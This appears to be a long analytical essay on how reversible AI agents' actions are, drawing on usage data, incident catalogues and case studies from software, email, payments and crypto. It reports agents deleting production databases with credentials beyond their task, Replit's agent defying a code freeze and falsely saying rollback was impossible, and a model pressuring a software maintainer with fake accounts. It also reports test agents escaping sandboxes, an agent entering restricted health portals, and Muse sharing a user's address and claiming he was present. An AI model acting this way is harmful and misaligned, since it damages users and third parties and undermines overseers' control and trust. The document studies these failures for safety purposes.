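A developer who makes an agent wait for permission before every edit makes the mistake Bezos described. The figures from the $5 check show how much this can cost. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, eight of them irreversible, and a check catches every mistake. As before, each action has a 1% chance of being a mistake, which costs $50 if the action is reversible and $50,000 if it isn't.

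| Policy for 1,000 actions | Cost of checks | Expected loss from mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $4,496 | $4,496 |
| Check everything | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Check only the eight irreversible actions | $40 | $496 | $536 |

On these figures, checking everything costs more than checking nothing, so Bezos has a point. But checking nothing costs about eight times as much as checking the right eight actions. If the developer overlooks two of those eight, the cost of selective checking rises from $536 to $1,526.

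Bezos's distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions therefore supports quick trial and error only for people who can tell which kind they are making. An executive about to sell a division almost certainly knows the sale is hard to undo, but an agent acts quickly, and its reversible and irreversible actions can look alike.

A reversible decision can also include irreversible steps. The shop owner can close a discount scheme today and reopen it tomorrow, so she is right to treat closing it as a two-way door. But closing it involves emailing customers, and those emails can't be unsent. She could follow Bezos's advice exactly, hand the job to an agent because the decision is easy to reverse, and still regret what the agent emailed to customers.

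Bezos wrote in a footnote that companies that habitually rush irreversible decisions "go extinct before they get large", and he acknowledged that there was undoubtedly some survivorship bias. He gave no figures. If he was right, the careful habits of large companies are poor evidence about the habits of the small companies now building agents, because the careless ones haven't had time to fail.

### How rare irreversible actions are

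Perhaps developers treat most agent actions as reversible because most of them are. The fullest evidence comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. It also studied sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying records, so they had Claude label them.

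Claude judged that 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

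People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

The Claude Code data show how supervision varies with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that the agent never had to wait for permission. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.)

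Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The company therefore argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, since these would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

That reading is plausible, and it suits coding, where someone can usually stop the agent and repair its mistake. It is less reassuring about irreversible actions, because interrupting an agent can't recall an email it has already sent. Most interruptions also weren't attempts to prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

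The rise in auto-approval is also hard to interpret. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the increase may come from people finding the auto-approval setting. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The figures also don't show whether experienced users turn on auto-approval mainly where the agent can do no lasting damage, which one would need to know to tell good judgement from complacency.

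### From single calls to whole runs

Even a 0.8% share of irreversible calls matters when an agent may make dozens or hundreds of calls in one run. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a run of *n* calls included at least one would be 1 − 0.992ⁿ. That is 8% for 10 calls, 33% for 50, just over 50% for 87 and 55% for 100.

Short runs therefore reduce this risk considerably. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey in which 68% of people deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervened.

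The true share of 100-call runs that include an irreversible call is probably well below 55%, because irreversible calls cluster. An agent that edits code and runs tests may make none all day, while one that answers customers may send an email every few calls. At a rate of 0.8%, 1,000 runs of 100 calls each would contain 800 irreversible calls. If those calls fell at random, about 550 of the runs would include at least one. If they all came from agents that send 20 emails per run, only 40 runs, or 4%, would include any.

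The share of runs with any irreversible calls is 0.8 divided by the average number of such calls in those runs. That share could exceed 55% only if the calls were spread across runs more evenly than chance would produce, for instance if most runs ended with a single email reporting the result.

The clustering of irreversible actions in certain agents affects who is exposed to them, but not how many there are. A company that knows which of its agents send emails can guard those and leave the rest alone. But clustering can mislead a developer who has worked only with coding agents, since her own experience may suggest that the rate of irreversible actions is close to zero.

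None of these figures is an accident rate. Most irreversible actions are presumably what somebody wanted, such as a correct email to the right customer. If 1% of the 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample were mistakes, that would be about 80 mistakes.

### What the 0.8% leaves out

Anthropic is open about the weaknesses of its data. Its staff checked Claude's labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits.

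The label "irreversible" is also open to doubt. A labeller who sees only one call and the conversation around it will often not know the settings and access rights that determine whether anyone can restore a dropped table. Claude could have mislabelled calls either way, so the 0.8% could be too high or too low. Some calls were probably also tests. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample were real.

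Counting calls also gives more weight to long jobs than to short ones. If a coding job makes 198 calls, all of them reversible edits, and a customer-service job makes two, the second of which emails a customer, only 0.5% of the calls are irreversible, yet half of the jobs include one. The researchers saw each API call in isolation, so they could not work out the share of jobs with an irreversible call. They could also have missed harm that builds up over several calls that each look harmless.

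The largest doubt is how far the figure applies beyond software. In *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, Haldar argues that programming is unusual because people can run code and see at once whether it works, whereas the results of a marketing campaign may take months to appear. Software also has version control and backups, which make many actions reversible.

Anthropic did not publish separate rates of irreversible actions for coding and other work, but an invented example shows why the mix of work matters. Suppose the rate were 0.1% in software and 1.5% elsewhere. If calls were split evenly between the two, the average would be 0.8%. If software fell to a fifth of calls, the average would rise to about 1.2%, even though agents had become no more reckless in either kind of work.

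Agents are acting more. Stein studied 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Software tools still made up 90% of downloads, and most of the tools for acting supported medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Downloads don't show what an agent went on to do, and editing a file also counts as a change, so the rise doesn't mean that irreversible actions have more than doubled.

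Anthropic's sample ends in early 2026, months before OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse brought personal agents to a mass market. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, but all are from Claude Code. The 0.8% is thus a reasonable estimate for one company's business customers at a time when agents mostly wrote software, but it should not be used for an agent that handles someone's email and bank account.

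### How far the defence answers the worry

Reliability engineers' practices show that the software industry as a whole has not forgotten about permanent damage. They don't show whether the people who set up agents are equally cautious, and Google's experience with launches suggests that many developers needed others to be cautious for them.

Bezos and Pan largely agree. Both want people to slow down before actions that can't be reversed, and Bezos's argument is an objection only to slowing agents down on every action.

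Irreversible actions are rare, so developers are right about most of what agents do. That doesn't mean they judge the irreversible actions well, and the rarity may make those harder to judge. A developer whose agent takes eight irreversible actions in every 1,000 is learning from the kind of experience that led the students in Hertwig's study to give rare losses too little weight.

Blaming a missing safeguard also does not rule out poor judgement. If an agent had a password it should never have had, somebody gave it that password. That person may have been in a hurry or not known how much the password unlocked. They may also have handed it over because every earlier mistake had been easy to fix, in which case the defender and Pan would be describing the same accident.

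## What recorded agent accidents show about failed recovery

Owners who write about what an agent destroyed often reveal what they had expected to be able to restore. This helps readers assess whether people misjudged the risk, as Pan argues, whether the agent had more access than its job required, or whether a provider had designed a service badly. More than one explanation can be true of the same accident, and the people who write the accounts usually have a reason to prefer one.

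### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. His account of what happened, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, appeared the next day.

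The agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do that it needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single command, and within nine seconds it had deleted the volume, which held both the live database and Railway's backups of it.

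Crane's newest usable backup was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so the 30 minutes excludes the wait before they made contact. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the whole recovery took two days.

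Railway could do this because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own, according to Abdelwahab's public explanation for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen.

The deletion was therefore reversible, but only by Railway, and for two days Crane had no way of knowing that. Restoring the database did not reverse all the effects, because nobody could undo the disruption the rental firms had already faced on Saturday.

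### What Railway's customers thought they could undo

Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." He had relied on backups stored in the same volume as the data, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

Railway's own staff may have made the opposite mistake. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer sent the same command and deleted the wrong volume, which held a live database. In the help thread *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway did let customers reverse a deletion within 48 hours, but only if they had deleted the volume through its website. If the offsite backups covered this customer too, as Abdelwahab's description implies, the employee declared data lost that somebody at Railway might have been able to restore.

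After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by command. It doesn't cover everything a customer can delete.

| How someone deletes data held at Railway | Time to undo it in mid-April 2026 | Time to undo it after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the volume on the website | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Deletes the volume by command | None | 48 hours |
| Tells the database itself to drop its tables | None, without the customer's own backup | None, without the customer's own backup |

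In May, another customer ran into the case in the last row. In the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported losing a business's bookings, customer records and financial records, and asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. A reply explained that Railway could not provide one because the storage was intact and the database had carried out a valid instruction. The customer was left trying to rebuild the data from the database's transaction log, and said Railway's post about PocketOS had made its protection sound broader than it was. Neither of these two customers mentioned an agent, but the second thread shows how a well-publicised rescue can lead people to expect another, much as Dillon's near misses did.

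### Who misjudged what at PocketOS

Provider design seems the best explanation for the damage at PocketOS. Railway had already built a delay to protect people who deleted a volume by mistake, but a program that sent the same request got no delay. Excess permission also contributed, since the agent could not have deleted anything without the token. Crane and Railway disagree about who was at fault for the excess permission. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the option wasn't obvious when creating a token.

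Crane misjudged the risk, but he says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. By his account, he was misinformed rather than made careless by years of easy undo. But he had already contacted lawyers by the time he wrote, so he had a reason to stress what the vendors had failed to tell him.

One of the agent's rules does fit Pan's argument. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule prohibiting "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is where developers can recover most easily, and the rule as quoted doesn't mention databases or storage. Its author may have been thinking of damage to code. However, ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview in which Crane showed his rules on screen, describes a broader ban on destructive commands.

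The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, warns that an explanation produced after an action may be unrelated to what caused it. The agent's account is therefore weak evidence about why it deleted the volume.

### Replit and the rollback that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

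Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent told him that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback did not work for databases. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked, as he said in posts that LatestLY reproduced.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this "unacceptable". In a post quoted by The Stack, he also said that Replit had backups and customers could restore a whole project with one click. The evidence that the agent made a false statement about rollback comes from Lemkin's account, which is consistent with Masad's description of the backups.

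Pan worries about agents that assume an undo button exists, but in this case the agent said there was none when there was. That mistake can also do permanent damage, because an owner who believes the data is gone may stop looking for a backup until it has expired. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent, and that he would now because he better understands how often such systems say false things.

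The deletion itself most likely happened because development work could reach the live database. Replit responded by automatically separating the development database from the live one. It also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan, which suggests that until then a freeze was just an instruction to the agent. Replit now keeps a history of both databases and lets only people who can already edit a database restore it.

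An experiment supports this explanation. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported accidents on isolated computers and gave current models the same kind of task. For nearly every accident, they built a matching version without the suspected cause. In their version of the Replit accident, the project's tests used the live database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work wiped 1,206 records. Models did this in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, no records were lost in 15 sessions.

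This shows that a shared database is enough to cause such a loss. We can't tell whether Replit's agent went wrong in the same way, since nobody outside the company has its logs. Wang and colleagues also tried two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, in three sessions each. Both asked for permission and deleted nothing.

### Moves and copies that destroyed files

Moving a file is normally easy to undo, since the owner can move it back. In the summer of 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly reconstructs what happened from Gupta's post. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder.

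When a file is moved to a folder that doesn't exist, some systems rename the file to the folder's name instead, so moving several files this way can make each one overwrite the last. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, records a case in which the moves overwrote all but one file and attempts to reverse them reportedly failed. The case remains the account of one person, Gupta, whose post about it has since disappeared.

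Gupta's agent was wrong about the state of the folder, and that made an ordinarily reversible action irreversible. Vanlightly points out that an agent with such a mistaken belief is also a poor choice to carry out the repair, because it is still acting on that belief. A copy made beforehand would have saved the files. Excess permission and provider design don't explain this loss well. Gupta had asked the agent to move those files, so it needed access to them.

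Copying files before deleting them does not always protect them. A user of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, reported that it had destroyed documents while reorganising them. Apple's iCloud had moved the documents' contents off the computer and left empty placeholders. Cowork copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. To the agent, this would have looked like the cautious way to move files.

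This accident was unusually easy to reproduce. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt it, Codex and Claude Code each lost the files in all three sessions, but neither did any harm in 27 sessions covering nine other accidents. The placeholders passed the check the user had asked for. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make the mistake.

### Accidents with disputed causes

Some well-known cases are harder to use as evidence. In 2026, Claude Code deleted DataTalks.Club's live systems by running a command that destroys every server and database on a list. Wang and colleagues class this as an action on the wrong target, but Alexey Grigorev, whose account they cite, blamed himself in its title, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. A reconstruction of the accident, in which the agent had an out-of-date list, produced no harm in six sessions with Codex and Claude Code, perhaps because a short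 test leaves out the conversation that led up to the real command.

News reports attributed a 2025 outage in Amazon's cloud service to Kiro, the company's own coding agent, which they said had decided to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon rejects that account and blames "misconfigured access controls". Both accounts could be true, since an agent could have chosen badly while holding access it should not have had, but they would call for different repairs.

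Another 2026 headline blamed an agent for the loss of a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed it to human error.

In other cases, recovery depended on a stranger's cooperation. One agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet sent a large sum to someone who had told it a sad story online, apparently because it confused two units. News reports valued the transfer at between $250,000 and $442,000. When Wang and colleagues recreated this accident, only an older, weaker model repeated it.

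### Tests that reached outsiders

AI companies and governments test agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off computer systems that the testers can wipe and start again. A sandbox protects people outside it only as long as the agent can't act beyond it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test with live internet access. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The institute could reset its own machines but could not take back messages the maintainer had already seen. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks.

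The same month, agents in a test at OpenAI escaped sandboxes that the company had meant to isolate. Wang and colleagues summarise an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face reported that agents had reached internal datasets and service credentials over a weekend. A company can compensate for part of this damage by replacing stolen credentials, but nobody can reverse the disclosure of whatever the agents copied or passed on.

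In June, an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals, including one for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September and began investigating that month, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Wang and colleagues built a version of the incident in which the browser had a saved sign-in. Five models used it to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, but did so in none of the 30 sessions without the suspected cause. Excess permission explains that result better than any belief about whether the action could be undone.

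OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company announced that it now trains such models without live internet access, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time. It can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would have been too slow for PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds and nobody had noticed anything to halt.

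### What the two catalogues count

Two groups have tried to collect agent accidents systematically. They used different rules, so their totals are not rival estimates of the same number.

Wang and colleagues started with 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and kept 199. Each incident had to have a source supporting the report and involve harm caused by an action the agent had chosen. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, agents whose owners intended harm, and incidents nobody could reproduce without training a model. They included attacks that researchers had only demonstrated, as long as the target was a real product.

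Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. They required each record to have a web source and an exact quotation that established the event. They also included cases where an AI system was only the target of an attack, or where a person acted on its output.

| | Wang and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues |
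|---|---|---|
| Entries | 199 | 487 |
| Entries with real harm | 72 | 184 |
| Entries with real harm and no attacker | 62 | 87 |

The smaller catalogue has 13 incidents without an attacker from 2025 and 77 from January to October 2026. Incidents with an attacker grew much less, from 50 to 59. Part of the difference comes from AI companies publishing more about their own tests. Of the 90 incidents without an attacker, 62 did harm in ordinary use, and nearly all the others came from such tests.

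Data loss was the most common kind of real harm, accounting for 32 of the 72 cases, followed by disclosure of data and escapes from containment, with ten each. Not all 32 losses were permanent, since the catalogue includes the Replit deletion, and Lemkin recovered that data.

The larger catalogue's 87 cases include accidents with robots and other machines that don't use generative AI. Only 34 involved a generative system that took the action itself. Kumar and colleagues considered recording whether each event was reversible, but too few sources included that information. As a result, the catalogue, which is the largest collection of agent accidents, can't show how many could be undone.

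### Why publicity distorts the record

Public accounts of agent accidents can overstate how often recovery fails, because a developer who restores a deleted table in five minutes has little reason to tell a journalist. Suppose agents cause 1,000 accidental deletions and all but ten are reversed. If one in 100 of the reversed deletions and half of the permanent ones become public, readers will hear of about ten reversed deletions and five permanent ones. A third of the public cases would then be permanent, compared with 1% of all cases.

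The PocketOS and Replit accidents show that publicity can also depend on whether the owner believes the data is lost. Crane and Lemkin both wrote their most alarming posts while they thought their data was gone. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. If Railway had restored his database within the hour, far fewer people would have heard of the accident.

The records also depend on who publishes incidents. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Kumar and colleagues note that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes look worse than companies that say little, and that people seldom report a safeguard that worked. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose. Wang and colleagues likewise expect their catalogue to contain too many incidents that people like to write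 about.

Relying on publicized accidents can also make the problem look smaller than it is. A company that permanently loses customer records may prefer to keep quiet, and some losses are never noticed. The catalogues show that certain accidents happen, but not how likely a mistake is, which a developer would need to know to decide whether a $5 check is worthwhile.

### Misjudged risk or too much access

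The causes recorded in the smaller catalogue don't settle the dispute either. Wang and colleagues attributed 23 of the 72 cases of real harm to a wrong target and 21 to "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent took a drastic step that a human organisation would normally have limited or confirmed. But they gave each case only one cause, the one closest to the agent's decision, and used unchecked authority only when nothing else fitted. An agent that deletes the wrong database with a password it should never have had counts as a wrong target, so excess access probably contributed to more than 21 cases.

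In experiments that rebuilt 108 accidents, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when the suspected cause was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. Differences between the accidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the models explained 2%. Switching models would therefore have helped much less than changing the system the model worked in.

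The agents also misjudged the risk. Wang and colleagues reran accidents that a model had already repeated, this time adding a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, for example that the tests would delete the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only one of 40 sessions. The other models improved less, and the worst still caused harm in 62% of sessions. With a neutral note of the same length instead of the warning, the models caused harm in 83% to 98% of sessions.

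In 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, the agent never mentioned the hazard in its own text before acting, even though in 64 of those sessions it had already received output showing the hazard. These agents could do damage because they had access, but many would have done less if they had recognised what they were about to do.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes the closest published case on the judgement of developers rather than agents. Three developers on one team had turned off approval for their agents' individual commands because the requests interrupted their work. Their computers also held credentials that could reach live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents dropped tables in production.

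Both deleted tables were temporary ones that the developers had recently created and planned to rebuild. A review found that the deletions matched the intended work and that the company had lost no data, so it didn't treat them as security incidents. But nothing in the set-up would have stopped an agent from dropping a table of customer records in the same way.

Salomon and colleagues work for a security firm, Bluebear Security, and have withheld the underlying records. They don't present the case as typical. It shows that a team can combine automatic approval with access to production, but not why this team did so. The developers may have been used to easy undo, or they may not have connected a time-saving setting with the credentials already on their computers. Nobody lost anything, so the case wouldn't qualify as an accident in Wang and colleagues' catalogue.

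## What can be taken back in email, payments and physical action

Crane got his data back because Railway had kept a copy that he didn't know about and couldn't have restored himself. Undoing a mistake outside software also often depends on whether a bank, a shop or a stranger decides to help. Shops refund purchases and banks return money every day, so the claim in tianpan.co's *The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* that "the world does not have a rollback button" is not literally true. But a person who wants her money back seldom controls the whole process the way a developer restoring a file does.

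### Email after it leaves

Gmail's "Undo Send" button works by delaying the email. After a user clicks Send, Gmail waits 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on a setting, and clicking Undo in that time cancels the email before it is sent. Jim Gray's rule for real actions also held them back, but only until the work behind them had succeeded, whereas Gmail sends the email when the time runs out, whether or not that work has succeeded. The delay is a feature of Gmail's own apps, so an agent that sends mail through the Gmail API gets no delay, just as Railway customers who deleted a volume by command once got none.

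Once an email has been sent, the recipient's side controls it. Under SMTP, the standard that mail servers follow, the server that accepts a message becomes responsible for delivering it, and the sender has no command for taking it back. Microsoft's Outlook can recall a message, but only when the sender and recipient have Microsoft-hosted mailboxes in the same organisation, which controls both. The current version can remove a message that a colleague has already opened, unless an administrator has turned this off. The colleague may still remember what it said, and Outlook can't remove a copy she has forwarded to a friend.

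The shop owner's customer is outside the organisation, so the owner can only send a correction. That works best if the customer reads it before acting on the first message. If she has already bought from a competitor because she thought her discount code had expired, the correction won't recover the sale.

Of the four levels of reversibility in the essay on tianpan.co, email is in the third, reversible only by compensation, and a text message to a customer's phone is in the fourth, irreversible. This distinction is hard to defend, because a sender can correct a text as easily as an email. The essay also gives each tool one level, whatever the task. This saves developers from repeating the argument for every feature, but it ignores the difference between an email that misinforms a customer and one that discloses someone else's data. Anthropic's 0.8% figure may instead overstate how many actions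 are irreversible, by counting emails that a follow-up could correct.

### Passwords, addresses and other disclosures

Deleting a public post stops new readers from finding it on that page, but archives and screenshots may survive, and the author usually can't find out who has read it.

Her options depend on what the post contained. A leaked password is dangerous only while it works, so its owner can make it useless by changing it. Banks similarly replace a stolen card's number. People who saw the old password or card number may still know it, but they can no longer use it.

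The owner of an exposed password may have very little time to act before somebody uses it. In *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), Meli, McNiece and Reaves searched GitHub for passwords and keys that developers had published by accident. They could find a new one a median of 20 seconds after it appeared, and a thief could run the same search. Deleting the password in a later commit doesn't solve the problem, because the history that lets developers easily undo other mistakes also keeps the earlier commit, and everyone with a copy of that history can still read the password.

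A home address is hard to replace once a stranger has it. In September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb knowing. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse told him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb wasn't there.

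Robb and the buyer later made amends, but the buyer still knows where Robb lives. When Sood (2026) reported the incident in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones it already had. If Robb had allowed Muse to complete the sale, he may have allowed it to share his address without realising, since a buyer needs an address to collect a keyboard.

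People also disclose information to the agents. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card account can read its whole transaction history within a second. The owner can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen. The company that runs the agent can still delete its copies of the data, and OpenAI lets users of its Dots agents request deletion.

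### Card payments

Suppose an agent uses its owner's credit card to buy the wrong printer. The owner can ask the shop for a refund, though the shop may deduct postage. If the shop refuses, she can ask the bank that issued her card for a chargeback. The bank then reclaims the money from the shop's bank under the card network's rules, and the shop can contest the claim with evidence.

Visa and Mastercard both allow her about 120 days from the purchase to do this, and a decision typically comes 60 to 120 days later, according to ATXP's *Agent Payment Dispute Resolution*, a vendor article. The limit varies with the complaint. For goods that never arrive, for example, Visa counts from the expected delivery date. US law separately gives credit card holders 60 days from the first statement showing a billing error to report it in writing, and the bank then has at most 90 days to resolve it.

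The owner probably can't dispute the charge for the printer. A cardholder can dispute a charge for something defective, undelivered or different from its description, or a charge she didn't authorise. This printer works and matches the order. Under Regulation Z, the US rules on consumer credit, a charge is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so. An owner who told her agent to buy a printer has arguably given it that authority, even if it chose badly.

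Robylon, a software vendor, wrote in 2026 that no government had yet passed a law specifically on who is liable for an agent's purchases. It added that American Express had committed to covering mistaken purchases by agents on its network. Customers with other cards can't rely on that commitment.

Even a successful chargeback only moves the loss from the customer to the shop. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to shops, points out that the shop loses the revenue and pays a fee whether the agent or the customer caused the problem.

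### Bank transfers and final settlement

Large transfers between banks, by contrast, are final because the recipient often needs to spend the money at once. A bank that receives $50 million in the morning may pay it to someone else by noon. If the sender could take the money back, the second payment might fail, and so might any payment that depended on it. Gray gave the same reason for making database commits final.

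Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, has no chargebacks because, under the Fed's Regulation J, a payment is final by the time the Fed has credited the receiving bank's account. The Fed also runs FedNow, which lets banks make payments for households and businesses within seconds at any hour, and those payments are final too. The sender's bank can ask for the money back but can't take it.

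US states govern business transfers under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a payment, the sender can cancel it only in a few cases, such as a duplicate, a wrong recipient or an excessive amount. Even then, the recipient's bank normally has to agree, and it can recover the money from its customer only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows.

Some governments have reduced the harm from irreversible bank transfers without making them reversible. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, and the original transfer stands. The scheme doesn't help a customer who typed the wrong amount. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before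 a customer sends a transfer. This check is useful because the customer has few options afterwards.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

A mistake Citibank made on August 11, 2020 became a test of the law on mistaken payments. The bank handled the payments on a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. But it also repaid the entire loan with its own money, three years before it was due, and sent out nearly $900 million in total.

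The bank's software required staff to enter the transaction as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan, and then to divert the principal to an internal account. To divert it, they had to fill in three fields, but they filled in only one. Three people approved the payment. They saw a warning that money would leave the bank, but it didn't include the amount.

Citibank noticed the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, while others kept about $500 million. In February 2021, a federal judge in New York ruled that they could keep it. New York law lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a genuine debt if it had no notice of the mistake. The judge thought the lenders had reasonably assumed that a large bank meant to send them exactly what Revlon owed.

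An appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022. It held that the lenders had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked whether the payment was a mistake. The loan wasn't due, nobody had announced an early repayment, and Revlon's finances were so weak that its debt had been trading at a small fraction of its face value.

That ruling came 758 days after the payment. At an assumed interest rate of 2% a year, being without $500 million for that long cost Citibank about $21 million, before legal fees. Citibank could afford to wait, but a company with $2 million in the bank that mistakenly paid out $1.5 million might fail long before it won its case.

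The essay on tianpan.co classes a cleared wire transfer as irreversible because nothing either party does can restore the earlier state. But some of Revlon's lenders restored it by sending the money back. On August 12, 2020, nobody could have known whether the rest of the payment was reversible, and two courts later disagreed on the same facts.

### Cryptocurrency transfers

Someone who sends Bitcoin has no bank to ask for a reversal. Satoshi Nakamoto presented this as an advantage in the 2008 paper that introduced the currency, arguing that irreversible payments protect sellers from fraud.

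Thousands of computers keep copies of Bitcoin's ledger and add payments to it in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes. Each block builds on the one before, so to remove a payment, an attacker would have to redo its block and every later one faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks. Nakamoto calculated that an attacker with 10% of the network's computing power would have about a 20% chance of succeeding after one block, but only about a 0.02% chance after six blocks, or roughly an hour.

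Someone who sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address can only ask the recipient to return it, and the address doesn't reveal who that is. In a few cases, other people have intervened. Companies that issue stablecoins, which are tokens tied to an ordinary currency, can often freeze the tokens at an address. In 2016, someone drained about 3.6 million ether, the Ethereum network's cryptocurrency, from an investment fund called the DAO. Most of the people running the network then adopted new software that let the investors withdraw their money. Those who objected kept using the old ledger, which survives as Ethereum Classic. A person whose agent confuses two units, as one did in 2026, can't expect a network to change its software to recover the money.

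| Type of payment | How the sender can get the money back | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
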